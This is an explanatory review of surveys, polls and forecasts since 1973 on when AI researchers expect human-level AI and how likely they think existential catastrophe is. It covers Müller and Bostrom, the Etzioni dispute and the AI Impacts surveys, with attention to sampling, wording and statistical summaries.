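# How widely AI researchers believe that advanced AI could transform or endanger humanity

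## What is being measured, and how

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether machines will ever match people at every kind of intellectual work, and about what would happen to society and humanity if they did. Since the 1970s, people have tried many times to find out how opinion in the field is divided, using questionnaires, conference polls, interviews, panels of forecasters and open letters.

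*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than a third of the AI researchers who responded in 2023 gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports on a 2024 survey that asked several thousand researchers which one thing about AI worried them most, and only 3% named a threat to humanity's existence. Both results can be right, because a person can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about disinformation.

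### Four separate beliefs

People who discuss such results often run together four beliefs:

- that AI will match human abilities;
- that it will do so soon, for instance within twenty years;
- that it will transform society;
- that it could end humanity or permanently take away its power over its own future.

Anyone who expects AI to match humans soon must also expect that it will match them. Otherwise, a person can hold any of the four beliefs without the others. For example, someone can be sure that machines will match people one day but expect it to take a century. It is also possible to doubt that it will ever happen, yet think that if it does it will be soon, because present methods will either get there within a couple of decades or stall.

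Whether AI has already matched humans depends on the definition used. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) loosely means AI with roughly human ability across most intellectual work, but definitions differ widely in how much they require. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, means systems that can do "most economically valuable work" at least as well as people. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) require an AI to match the range and skill of a well-educated adult, which they test by adapting human intelligence tests in ten areas. They scored OpenAI's GPT-5 model at 57% overall and 0% for storing new long-term memories. A few months later, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argued in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* that it does. By then, Todd notes in *Do we already have AGI?*, researchers at Google DeepMind, who grade systems by level, had granted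 only "emerging" AGI. More evidence about what the models can do may not settle the disagreement. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), when a research team reported "sparks" of AGI in a model in 2023, supporters and critics of the claim largely agreed on what the model did but disagreed about whether it counted as AGI.

Survey organisers often prefer the term *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI), whose meaning has also changed. In the early 2010s it meant machines that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Grace and colleagues set a far higher bar by using it for unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Superintelligence* goes beyond all of these. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines it as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain of interest.

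AI may match human abilities decades before it transforms society. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes when a capability first exists, usually inside the company that built it, from when it spreads into widely used products and when it measurably affects jobs, productivity or security. Productivity gains across American manufacturing took two to four decades to appear after factories began to adopt electricity. So a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs before 2045 may both be correct. The delay with electricity is a poor guide to how long the delay with AI will be, because software spreads much faster than electric motors did. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months.

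AI could also transform society before any machine has the full range of human abilities. The grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) wanted a term for enormous effects that did not assume a human-like machine. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) defined *transformative AI* as AI that brings about a transition comparable to or larger than the agricultural or industrial revolution. A system would qualify if it could do the jobs that occupied most of the world's full-time workers in 2016, unaided and at similar cost. A system that could read the scientific literature, propose hypotheses and design experiments might also qualify, even if it was poor at much else. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) give the example of nuclear weapons, which have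 few uses but permanently changed warfare.

Muehlhauser complains in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* that most people who encounter the definition take it to mean something much smaller than intended, on the scale of the "fourth industrial revolution" of business talk. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone found four published definitions, all somewhat ambiguous, one of which required only "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power". Researchers who agree that AI will be transformative may therefore expect very different things.

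*Existential risk* is the risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its future. People often call this "doom" in conversation, but *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that the word may mean existential catastrophe in general, extinction, or permanent disempowerment. The choice of meaning can affect estimates, because anyone who counts a future in which people survive without power should give a probability at least as high as if they counted extinction alone.

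A person can fear such an outcome without expecting AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues list kinds of dangerous AI that could arrive before it, among them systems able to engineer pandemic pathogens or to run cyber campaigns against power grids. The reverse combination is common. In the survey by O’Donovan and colleagues 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable, and 87% thought that the benefits of AI outweigh its risks or balance them, so at least a third of the respondents must have held both views. (They gave no definition of AGI, and the 51% covers whatever each respondent had in mind.)

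### Ways of asking

Most of the large studies are surveys of researchers who have recently published papers. The organisers collect the researchers' names and write to all of them or to a random sample. Because they start from a list, they can work out what share replied and check whether some groups were more likely to reply than others. The answers may not be carefully thought out. Karnofsky suspected that most respondents answer off the cuff, without breaking the question into parts that they could investigate. Grace and colleagues found that only 7.6% of their respondents had thought extensively about the timing of smarter-than-human AI. That low figure is also evidence against the suspicion that people with a cause had flooded the survey.

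Polling the members of a society or the audience of a conference is simpler, but the results depend on who can join or attend. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, polled the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, which accepts only published researchers. They also polled people at AGI conferences, who were committed to the view that the field should return to pursuing AGI. A reader who sees only "AI experts" in a headline cannot tell which kind of group answered.

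An interviewer can ask what a person means by AGI, follow up on an odd answer and hear the reasons behind a number. But a few dozen interviews cannot establish what percentage of the field agrees, and some people are more guarded face to face than on an anonymous form. O'Donovan and colleagues took an approach between the two. They let respondents describe their main worry in their own words, then sorted 3,718 replies by hand into 51 categories. This avoids suggesting worries to respondents, but the researchers have to judge which category each reply belongs in.

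A forecasting panel is a group recruited to make predictions, often more than once. It may include people who have predicted other things well. Members can have time to look up evidence and argue with one another, and repeated rounds show how their views change with events. However, the panel is usually small, and the organisers choose its members. Sarma and colleagues also warn that accuracy on short-term questions does not guarantee accuracy about an unprecedented event decades away.

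Signatures on a public statement show that named people will stand behind its wording, but not how many colleagues read it and declined.

### Who answers, and which words they answer

Survey organisers choose whom to invite from a list called a *sampling frame*. No ready-made list of AI researchers exists. O'Donovan and colleagues built one from 43,325 papers in the AI sections of a large online archive. Their list has 165,226 authors, including scientists who apply AI tools in other fields and social scientists who study AI. Grace and colleagues included only authors published in six leading conferences and journals. Neither list includes engineers who build models inside companies but publish nothing.

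The *response rate* is the share of those invited who answered, and it depends on what counts as answering. O’Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 people, of whom 7,595 started the survey, 5,318 completed it and 4,260 remained in the final analysis. The response rate could therefore be 7.6%, 5.3% or 4.3%, and the published figure is the first. Grace and colleagues, who paid their participants, had a response rate of 15% in 2023. Neither published rate is unusual for a survey sent to a long list of busy specialists.

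A low response rate skews a survey's results only if the people who don't reply would have answered differently from those who do. This is called *non-response bias*. Suppose organisers invite 1,000 researchers, 150 reply, and 60 of those (40%) give extinction at least a 10% chance. If the other 850 have the same mix of views, the true share is also 40%. If only one in ten of the 850 would have given that answer, the true share is 14.5%. Organisers can't see the missing answers, so they look for indirect signs of bias. Grace and colleagues limited what the invitation revealed about the subject, then compared response rates across groups and found that most were similar. This makes a large bias less likely, though people of the same age and seniority can still differ in how much the topic interests them.

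*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of people who attended a discussion of AI existential risk at Harvard University. Before the event, they put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment at 50.5% on average, about three times the average among AI researchers on nearly the same question. The paper lists the audience's self-selection among the likely reasons for the difference, along with a small change of wording, a different answer format and the two years of AI progress between the surveys.

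A question's wording and format can change answers greatly even when its substance stays the same, which is known as a *framing effect*. The most extreme case that Grace and colleagues cite comes from a study of the general public by Karger and colleagues (2023), in which college graduates estimated the size of existential risks from AI. Their answers differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the question was asked, and those who had first seen the odds of some rare events gave much lower estimates. AI researchers have more practice with numbers, so framing may affect them less, but few people have a probability of extinction already in mind.

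### One set of answers, four headlines

Even with a perfect sample and a clear question, someone has to summarize the answers. Suppose ten researchers put the chance of AI causing human extinction at 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 15, 40 and 80 percent. All the headlines below would be true.

| Summary | Result | Headline |
|---|---|---|
| Median (the middle of the ranked answers) | 5% | Typical AI researcher sees a 5% chance of extinction |
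| Mean (the sum divided by ten) | 15.8% | AI researchers put the chance of extinction at 16% on average |
| Share answering 5% or more | 60% | Most AI researchers see at least a 1-in-20 chance of extinction |
| Share answering 10% or more | 40% | Four in ten AI researchers see at least a 1-in-10 chance of extinction |

The mean is three times the median because two people, who answered 40 and 80, contribute 120 of the 158 points in the sum. Without the person who answered 80, the mean drops to 8.7% and the median stays at 5%. Real answers to this question are lopsided in the same way. The median better describes a typical respondent, but the mean is also valid because it reflects the few people who are very worried.

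The shares depend on the threshold the writer chooses, and because people favor round numbers, "at least" and "more than" can give different results. Of the ten researchers, 60% gave extinction at least a 5% chance, but only 40% gave it more than 5%. A newspaper could just as truthfully report that nine in ten researchers think humanity will probably survive AI, since only one put the chance of extinction above 50%. It would be wrong to report that 40% of researchers expect extinction, because 40% is the share who see more than a 5% risk, not the share who think extinction is likely.

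### Why climate science was easier to count

Nobody can state the view of AI researchers as clearly as climate scientists' agreement that human activity is warming the planet. The climate question concerned a cause already at work, on which scientists had measurements and published findings, so anyone gauging agreement could count the papers that attributed the warming to human activity as well as survey the scientists.

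A typical AI paper reports a method and how well it worked, which gives researchers no reason to state a probability of extinction. Sarma and colleagues reviewed writing about the arrival of AGI and found that most of it appears on blogs, discussion forums and forecasting sites, so counting the views expressed there would mainly measure the opinions of people who choose to write about the subject. Two researchers who put the chance of extinction at 2% and 20% agree that it is unlikely, but their estimates differ tenfold, and whether that counts as consensus depends on what the answer is for. No expert has a track record of predicting AGI, so nobody can weight forecasts by past accuracy. Better definitions would remove part of the disagreement, but according to Sarma and colleagues, people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often still reach very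 different conclusions about the timing and the risk.

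## The polls before 2020

Donald Michie, who directed the machine intelligence department at Edinburgh University, published one of the field's earliest polls in 1973. He asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence how many years it would take for a computer to show intelligence at the level of an adult human. Nobody chose five years, one chose ten, 17 chose twenty, 19 chose fifty and 25 chose more than fifty. (*Future progress in artificial intelligence* reprints these figures as percentages, but they add up to 62, so they are almost certainly numbers of people.) The median answer was fifty years, or about 2022.

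Michie also asked about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. About half of those who replied called it "negligible", most of the rest called it "substantial", and a few chose "overwhelming". He did not ask for probabilities, so "substantial" may have meant 5% to one person and 50% to another. Most of the 67 also expected machine intelligence to enhance human intellectual and cultural life, according to *Michie Survey*, by the research group AI Impacts. Michie did not explain how he had picked them.

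Michie had tried out the questionnaire in June 1972 on a small group of researchers who met on Lake Como to discuss the social implications of their work. Powell (2023), in *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents*, used archives to reconstruct the meeting. The group listed dangers such as losing control of systems too complex to understand, and suggested safeguards such as state monitoring of access to large databases. But the conclusion they all signed called for no action and said the technology needed more time to develop. Powell attributes this partly to worries about funding, because a review for the British government was about to recommend moving money away from research like Michie's.

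AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism* points out that Michie's respondents put human-level AI about as many years away as people polled four decades later did, although scientists who fear for their funding might be expected to promise quick results.

### Polls at conferences

In 2006, the organisers of a Dartmouth College conference marking fifty years of AI research asked the audience when, at the earliest, machines would be able to simulate learning and "every other aspect of human intelligence". Of the 123 people who voted, 41% said it would take more than fifty years and 41% said it would never happen. The wording may have made respondents more sceptical, because "every other aspect" could include emotion or consciousness, and a machine might be able to do a person's job without either.

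Two small polls published in 2011 produced much earlier dates. *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) reported the views of 21 people at a 2009 conference on AGI. Their median date for a 50% chance that a machine could pass as human in conversation was 2040, and for Nobel-quality science it was 2045. Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel (2010) wrote in *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* that opinions on the consequences "diverged wildly". Four of the 21 put the chance of a bad outcome for humanity above 60%, whether the builder was an open-source project, the US military or a private company. The conference was for people working directly towards AGI, and AI Impacts warns in its *AGI-09 Survey* that such people are probably far more optimistic about dates than the rest of the field.

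For *Machine Intelligence Survey* (2011), Sandberg and Bostrom collected responses from 35 people, about 41% of those present, at an Oxford University institute's conference on machine intelligence. They asked when machines could replace humans in virtually all cognitive tasks, and the median dates were 2050 for a 50% chance and 2150 for a 90% chance. Many respondents gave high probabilities to both extremely good and extremely bad consequences, so the split in the results did not come from two opposing groups. Only eight respondents gave AI or robotics as their main field, and Sandberg and Bostrom called the exercise an informal poll of a self-selected group.

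### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

Müller and Bostrom wanted more answers from a wider range of people. In 2012 and 2013 they sent a short online questionnaire to four groups:

- 88 participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, most of whom did no technical work and many of whom doubted claims of easy progress;
- 111 participants in two conferences on AGI held in Oxford in December 2012;
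- about 250 members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence;
- the 100 most-cited living authors in AI, according to a Microsoft index of academic papers.

They defined HLMI as a machine that could match a typical person at most human professions. They avoided established terms such as AGI, which might have linked the questionnaire to one camp. They later admitted that "most human professions" was unclear, since it could mean either most existing professions or the professions that most people work in.

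| Group | Replies | 50% chance of HLMI | 90% chance of HLMI | Chance of superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI | Chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory conference | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2048 | 2080 | 60% | 35% |
| AGI conferences | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2040 | 2065 | 90% | 36% |
| Greek association | 26 of 250 (10%) | 2050 | 2093 | 55% | 19% |
| Most-cited authors | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2050 | 2070 | 50% | 21% |
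| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2040 | 2075 | 75% | 31% |

The dates and the chances of superintelligence are medians, but the chances of a bad outcome are means.

Respondents assumed that nothing would seriously disrupt scientific work, then chose a year between 2012 and 5000 or ticked "never". The medians leave out everyone who ticked "never", which was seven people for the 50% chance and 28, or about one in six, for the 90% chance. The 2075 median therefore reflects only the answers of people who thought HLMI would become 90% likely at some point. Treating the other 28 answers as later than any date would tend to raise the median.

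The median respondent saw a 10% chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of high-level machine intelligence, and a 75% chance within thirty years. The most-cited authors saw only a 50% chance within thirty years.

Respondents then divided 100 percentage points among five possible long-run effects of HLMI on humanity. On average they gave 24 points to "extremely good", 28 to "on balance good", 17 to "more or less neutral", 13 to "on balance bad" and 18 to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". Müller and Bostrom summarized this as about a one-in-three chance that things would turn out badly. They presented the answers as opinions about superintelligence, although the question was about HLMI.

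### Whether the groups can be pooled

Pooling the four groups distorts the dates only slightly. The AGI group gave 2040 for a 50% chance and the others gave 2048 to 2050, a small gap for a forecast of this kind. The most-cited authors gave an earlier date for a 90% chance than the pooled sample did.

The results on catastrophe are harder to combine. The mean probability of an extremely bad outcome was 24% in the AGI group and 18% in the philosophy group, but 8% among the most-cited authors and 6% in the Greek association. The pooled figure of 18% is high because people from the conferences replied far more often. The AGI group was a fifth of those invited but 42% of those who replied, while the Greek association was almost half of those invited but 15% of those who replied. Weighting each group by the number invited lowers the figure to about 12%. Including only the Greek association and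 the most-cited authors lowers it to about 7%.

The groups also disagreed about how to build such a machine. In the AGI group, 46% thought whole brain emulation (copying a human brain in software) was among the most promising routes, while none of the most-cited authors did.

Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, objects that only 29 of the 170 were leading AI experts and that AGI researchers are likely to expect early success. People who study general intelligence may have thought harder about the question than people who build specialised systems, but the groups' answers should still be reported separately, because the proportions in which the groups happened to reply don't match those of any real population. Some people belonged to more than one group, and Müller and Bostrom counted their answers once for each.

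Sceptics may also have refused to take part. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI who had spoken at the philosophy conference, wrote back: "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." The invitation to the most-cited authors may have discouraged sceptics further, since it said the results would appear in Bostrom's forthcoming book, whose subtitle included the word "Dangers". To learn what non-respondents thought, Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 of them by email and got three more answers. Two most-cited authors expected HLMI earlier than their group's median, and one philosophy participant expected it later. Müller and Bostrom acknowledged that three answers are too few to rule out a bias. People who answer after a reminder may also differ from those who still refuse.

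Some critics did reply. In PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments*, the computer scientist Stephen Muggleton wrote that the current fear of AI was "largely driven by sales of books and films".

### The dispute of 2016

Bostrom used the pooled dates in his bestselling book *Superintelligence*. Oren Etzioni, who then headed the Allen Institute for AI, doubted that the dates represented the field's views. In March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) sent a one-question survey on his behalf to 193 of its Fellows, whom it honours for sustained contributions to AI. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* records that 80 replied, a response rate of 41%. That September Etzioni published the results in *MIT Technology Review* under the headline "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity".

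Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at UC Berkeley, replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, published in MIT Technology Review. They pointed out that Etzioni had never asked the Fellows about a threat, whereas Müller and Bostrom had asked the most-cited authors about good and bad outcomes.

| | Müller and Bostrom, most-cited authors | Etzioni, AAAI Fellows |
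|---|---|---|
| Question | "How positive or negative would be overall impact on humanity, in the long run?" | "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" |
| Subject | HLMI, assuming that it will exist | An intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field |
| Replies | 29 of 100 | 80 of 193 |
| Answers | On average, 60% for good outcomes, 19% for neutral, 13% for bad and 8% for extremely bad | Next 10 years: 0%; in 10–25 years: 7.5%; in more than 25 years: 67.5%; never: 25% |
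| What the answers support | Those who replied saw good outcomes as more likely, but gave bad ones a sizeable chance | Few of those who replied expected superintelligence before 2041 |
| What they leave open | When HLMI will arrive | Whether superintelligence would be dangerous |

Etzioni used the experts' estimates of when superintelligence would arrive to draw a conclusion about its danger, treating anything more than 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon". BioEdge, a bioethics news site, reported that 92% of the experts placed superintelligence beyond that horizon, a figure that combines the answers "more than 25 years" and "never".

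Only the 20 Fellows who answered "never" can reasonably count as seeing no threat from superintelligence. The 54 who answered "more than 25 years" may have disagreed widely about when it would arrive and whether it would be dangerous. Russell was one of them, and he was worried. Bostrom would have fitted the same category, since he had written that the dates in his own surveys gave too little weight to a late arrival.

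Dafoe and Russell argued that, by Etzioni's reasoning, people should also ignore catastrophic risks from climate change that are more than 25 years away. How long it takes to prepare for a distant danger partly determines whether it deserves attention now. Two advocates of safety research had already made this case in *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (World Economic Forum, 2014). They expected HLMI later than AI scientists typically do, but wanted safety research to start early because they thought it would take several decades.

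Dafoe and Russell stretched their evidence in places in their reply. They reported that more than half of the most-cited authors who responded gave at least a 15% chance to outcomes that were bad or extremely bad. With 29 respondents, 15 people are a majority, and "on balance bad" covers much milder outcomes than an existential catastrophe. They also joked that Etzioni could have used the headline "75 percent of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable", but a person can expect something to happen without thinking it inevitable. Etzioni had the better sample on dates, with nearly three times as many replies and a higher response rate.

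Etzioni replied in November 2016. He apologised for quoting an anonymous Fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and he maintained that his article had contributed unique data. He and his critics agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work.

### Experts, the public and policy

In early 2017 Walsh put Müller and Bostrom's question about dates to 200 authors from two major AI conferences, 101 robotics experts and 548 readers of a news website. The median date for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2061 among the AI experts, 2065 among the robotics experts and 2039 among the readers. From a list of 70 jobs, the readers thought an average of 36.5 were at risk of automation within two decades, compared with 31.1 for the AI experts and 29.0 for the robotics experts. The readers had reached the survey through an article about a computer beating top poker players, so they were not a cross-section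 of the public. Walsh noted that the forecasts from Müller and Bostrom's pooled sample, which gave a date of 2040, were closer to the readers' forecasts than to the experts'.

Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues asked researchers in autumn 2019 what should be done about AI, and published the results in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). The team wrote to 3,030 people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, and 524 of them (17%) answered at least part of the survey. Of these, 68% wanted the field to give AI safety a higher priority, and 59% agreed that research institutions should discuss the ethical implications of a paper before publishing it. The survey also found that 58% strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, and 31% said they would resign or threaten to resign if their own organisation did so.

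Researchers could have been among the 68% because they wanted reliable software, without fearing for humanity's survival. Zhang and colleagues described safety research as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend. The first AI Impacts survey, in 2016, used a definition centred on reducing risks and gave research on existential risk as an example, and 47% wanted safety research to have a higher priority. Opinion may have shifted in the three years between the surveys, but the change of definition could account for some or all of the increase.

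*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports that, in the same questionnaire, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of human-level machines by 2060. Human-level machines were defined as able to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The median respondent gave a 20% chance to an extremely good long-run outcome and a 2% chance to an extremely bad one, such as human extinction. The 2% is a median and the 8% among Müller and Bostrom's most-cited authors is a mean, so the difference between them is not evidence of a fall.

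## The AI Impacts surveys: when machines will outdo people

AI Impacts runs the longest series of polls of AI researchers. Katja Grace and her team carried out the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. They kept the questions nearly identical, so the results can show how opinion changes as well as how much researchers disagree. Two forecasts from the 2023 survey are hard to reconcile. One gave machines an even chance of being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, while the other gave them an even chance of being able to do every job only by 2116.

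### Whom the team asked

Most polls in the early 2010s reached people who happened to attend a particular conference. The ESPAI team instead writes to researchers who have recently published at leading AI venues. In 2016 and 2022 these were the machine learning conferences NeurIPS and ICML, and in 2023 the team added three more conferences and a journal. Grace and colleagues collected about 21,800 names in 2023 and found email addresses for 20,066. About 1,600 addresses failed, and 2,778 people, or 15% of the rest, responded. In 2022 the team invited only a random half of the researchers, because it shared its list with another survey, and 738 (17%) responded. The 2016 survey had 352 respondents.

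Before the main mailing in 2023, the team offered 5% of the list $50 to complete the questionnaire, which took about 16 minutes, and offered another 5% nothing. The group offered money replied much more often, so the team extended the offer to everyone. Payment gives people with no special interest in the subject a reason to answer. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", although it named some of the organisers and linked to earlier surveys. Critics have disputed whether these precautions worked, mainly for the answers on extinction. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, the team also tested its questions on people who explained aloud what they took each one to mean.

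Each respondent saw a random subset of the questions, and a random version of any question that had more than one. For example, each person gave forecasts for only four of 39 specific tasks. The 2023 survey's date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) therefore comes from 1,714 people, and its date for full automation from 774. Few of the others had refused to answer, since on average 96% of those who saw a question answered it.

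### How three answers become a date

Each respondent gives three points on a timeline. Half of them receive fixed probabilities and say how many years it will take until HLMI has a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of being feasible. The other half receive fixed years and give the chance that it will be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years. (The questions about jobs use 50 years in place of 40. The mismatch was a mistake in the first survey, and the team has kept it so that the results stay comparable.)

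The team then removes impossible answers, such as a chance that falls as time passes, and enters "never" as 100 million years. A program fits a curve called a gamma distribution to each person's three points to show the probability that the machine will be feasible by any given year. The curve starts at zero and can have a long tail into the distant future. Two numbers determine its shape, so it can pass exactly through two points but usually only near the third.

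Finally, the team averages the curves by taking the mean of all the respondents' probabilities for each future year. The forecast date is the year in which that mean reaches 50%. So "a 50% chance by 2047" does not mean that half of the researchers expected HLMI by 2047, or that 2047 is the average of the years they named. An average of years would be useless because a few people who answer "never" can dominate it. For example, the mean answer for a 50% chance of full automation was about 784,000 years.

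The form of the question makes a large difference. In 2023, the curves of people who received fixed probabilities reached a 50% chance of HLMI after 17 years, and the curves of people who received fixed years reached it after 34. Grace and colleagues don't know which form is more accurate, so they give both equal weight. The effect is already visible in the median answers before any curve-fitting, which come from Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*

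| What respondents had to estimate in 2023 | HLMI (every task) | Full automation of labour (every occupation) |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (full automation) | 50% | 10% |

Respondents asked when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would have a 50% chance of existing typically said in 20 years, but those asked how likely it was within 20 years typically said 30%. Respondents were randomly assigned to one question or the other, so the two groups should hold much the same views. One possible reason for the difference is that a question about the next ten or twenty years invites a low number, while a question about a 50% chance invites a date within the respondent's lifetime.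 Whatever the reason, many respondents can't have had a settled forecast in mind.

### The dates from 2016 to 2024

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of HLMI | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 10% chance of full automation | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| 50% chance of full automation | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the forecast date for an even chance of HLMI moved one year earlier, from 2061 to 2060. It then moved thirteen years earlier, to 2047, over the next fourteen months, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT. The forecast wait for an even chance fell from 45 years in 2016 to 38 in 2022 and 24 in 2023.

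The wider choice of venues in 2023 explains little of this. Respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML differed from the others by about three months in their forecasts for HLMI and about six years for full automation. The change in HLMI is also unlikely to be due to chance. Among people who received fixed probabilities, the wait for an even chance of HLMI was about 12 years shorter than in 2022, with a margin of error from about 8 to 17 years. The wait for full automation was about 38 years shorter, but the margin ran from 13 to 62 years, partly because only 202 people had answered that question in 2022. The 48-year drop in the published date for full automation is therefore much less certain than the 13-year drop for HLMI.

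Expectations about nearer goals changed far less. Across the 32 specific tasks in both surveys, such as folding laundry or writing a bestselling novel, the forecasts moved earlier by one year on average, and 11 of them moved later. The 10% date for HLMI moved by only two years, and in 2023 it was still later than in 2016. The events of 2022 and 2023 seem to have persuaded researchers mainly that getting from impressive systems to machines that can do everything would take less time than they had thought.

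Respondents also disagreed widely. Asked how many years it would take for HLMI to have a 50% chance of existing, the middle 70% gave answers from 7 to 50 years. Yet only 10% said their views on this question differed "a lot" from the typical AI researcher's. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI about 11 years earlier than everyone else, while citation counts and years in the field made no significant difference.

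The results of AI Impacts' 2024 survey, still listed as "coming soon" at the end of October 2025, have since appeared. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums up the respondents' view as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". The announcement gives no new forecast years for HLMI or full automation, so it shows that the forecasts moved earlier but not by how much. It also calls the survey the largest of AI researchers at the time, although 2,778 people had answered the previous one.

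### Every task by 2047, every job by 2116

Full automation of labour is reached when, for any occupation, machines could be built to do the work better and more cheaply than human workers. HLMI applies the same standard to tasks. Both questions include instructions to ignore jobs for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

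If an occupation is a bundle of tasks, machines that can do every task can do every occupation, so full automation should come no later than HLMI. But respondents put full automation 77 years after HLMI in the 2016 survey, 104 years after it in 2022 and 69 years after it in 2023. The medians in the table of raw answers, 20 years for HLMI and 70 for full automation, are also 50 years apart, so the averaging doesn't create the gap.

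Grace and colleagues write that they do not know the cause, but they have suggested several possibilities, including a difference in the instructions. Only the people forecasting HLMI had to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". The others could allow for wars, economic collapse or a ban on research. This probably explains some of the gap, but it could explain all of it only if respondents were very pessimistic. The typical respondent gave HLMI a 50% chance within 40 years and full automation a 10% chance within 50. Disruption alone would account for that difference only if respondents thought it about 80% likely that something would derail science.

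The order of the questions is another possible explanation. Before forecasting full automation, people estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They were then asked to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Many chose work close to their own. The most common category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77. Someone who has just thought of a job that is very hard to automate may give a later date than someone who has only read the words "every task".

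In the January 2024 preprint of the paper, Grace and colleagues added two suggestions drawn from their tests of the questions. People may think of physical work when they read about occupations but not when they read about tasks. They may also answer the occupations question as if it were about when employers will replace their staff, despite the instruction. That reading would make their dates later, because adoption takes time and laws or customers may prevent it.

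Physical work can't fully explain the contradiction. Respondents gave even odds that a machine could wire a new house within only 17 years, and they expected AI researchers, who work mostly at a screen, to be automated later than surgeons. They also expected both jobs to be automated only after HLMI arrives, so the contradiction appears even for single occupations.

The inconsistency appears for a single task too. The combined forecast for solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was 27 years, three years later than the forecast for machines being able to do every task. Different people answered the different questions, so perhaps no individual contradicted themselves. But the pattern suggests that people imagine something vaguer and less demanding when asked about "every task" than when asked about a concrete example. If so, respondents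 who gave dates for HLMI may not have taken its definition literally.

A third method, however, gave a result close to the HLMI date. Grace and colleagues asked people how long they had worked in their area of AI and how much of the distance to human-level ability the area had covered in that time. If an area had covered a quarter of the distance in five years, it would need another fifteen at the same pace. The median projection was 19 years, compared with 24 for HLMI and 93 for full automation. Most respondents also said that progress had sped up during their careers, which would shorten the wait further. But these projections concern separate areas, such as speech recognition, and an area can reach human level long before machines can do everything.

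### The reanalysis of December 2024

Adamczewski reanalyzed the 2023 answers to see how much the published dates depended on how the team had processed them. The gamma curves had fitted some individuals badly, but replacing them with curves flexible enough to pass through all three of a respondent's points hardly changed the overall result.

Replacing the mean with the median changed the forecast a good deal. Suppose five respondents' curves are at 5%, 10%, 20%, 75% and 90% in some early year. The median is only 20%, but the mean is 40% because the two high values raise it. In a later year, the same curves might be at 20%, 60%, 90%, 95% and 100%. The median is then 90%, but the mean is only 73%, mainly because of the one very low value. A forecast based on medians therefore starts lower and ends higher, which makes it look more confident.

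Adamczewski also pooled the answers about tasks and occupations, with equal weight for each question, reasoning that the two questions ask the same thing in different ways.

| Analysis of the 2023 answers | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Full automation, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions pooled, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

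(His recalculation with the original method puts an even chance of full automation in 2110, slightly earlier than the published 2116.)

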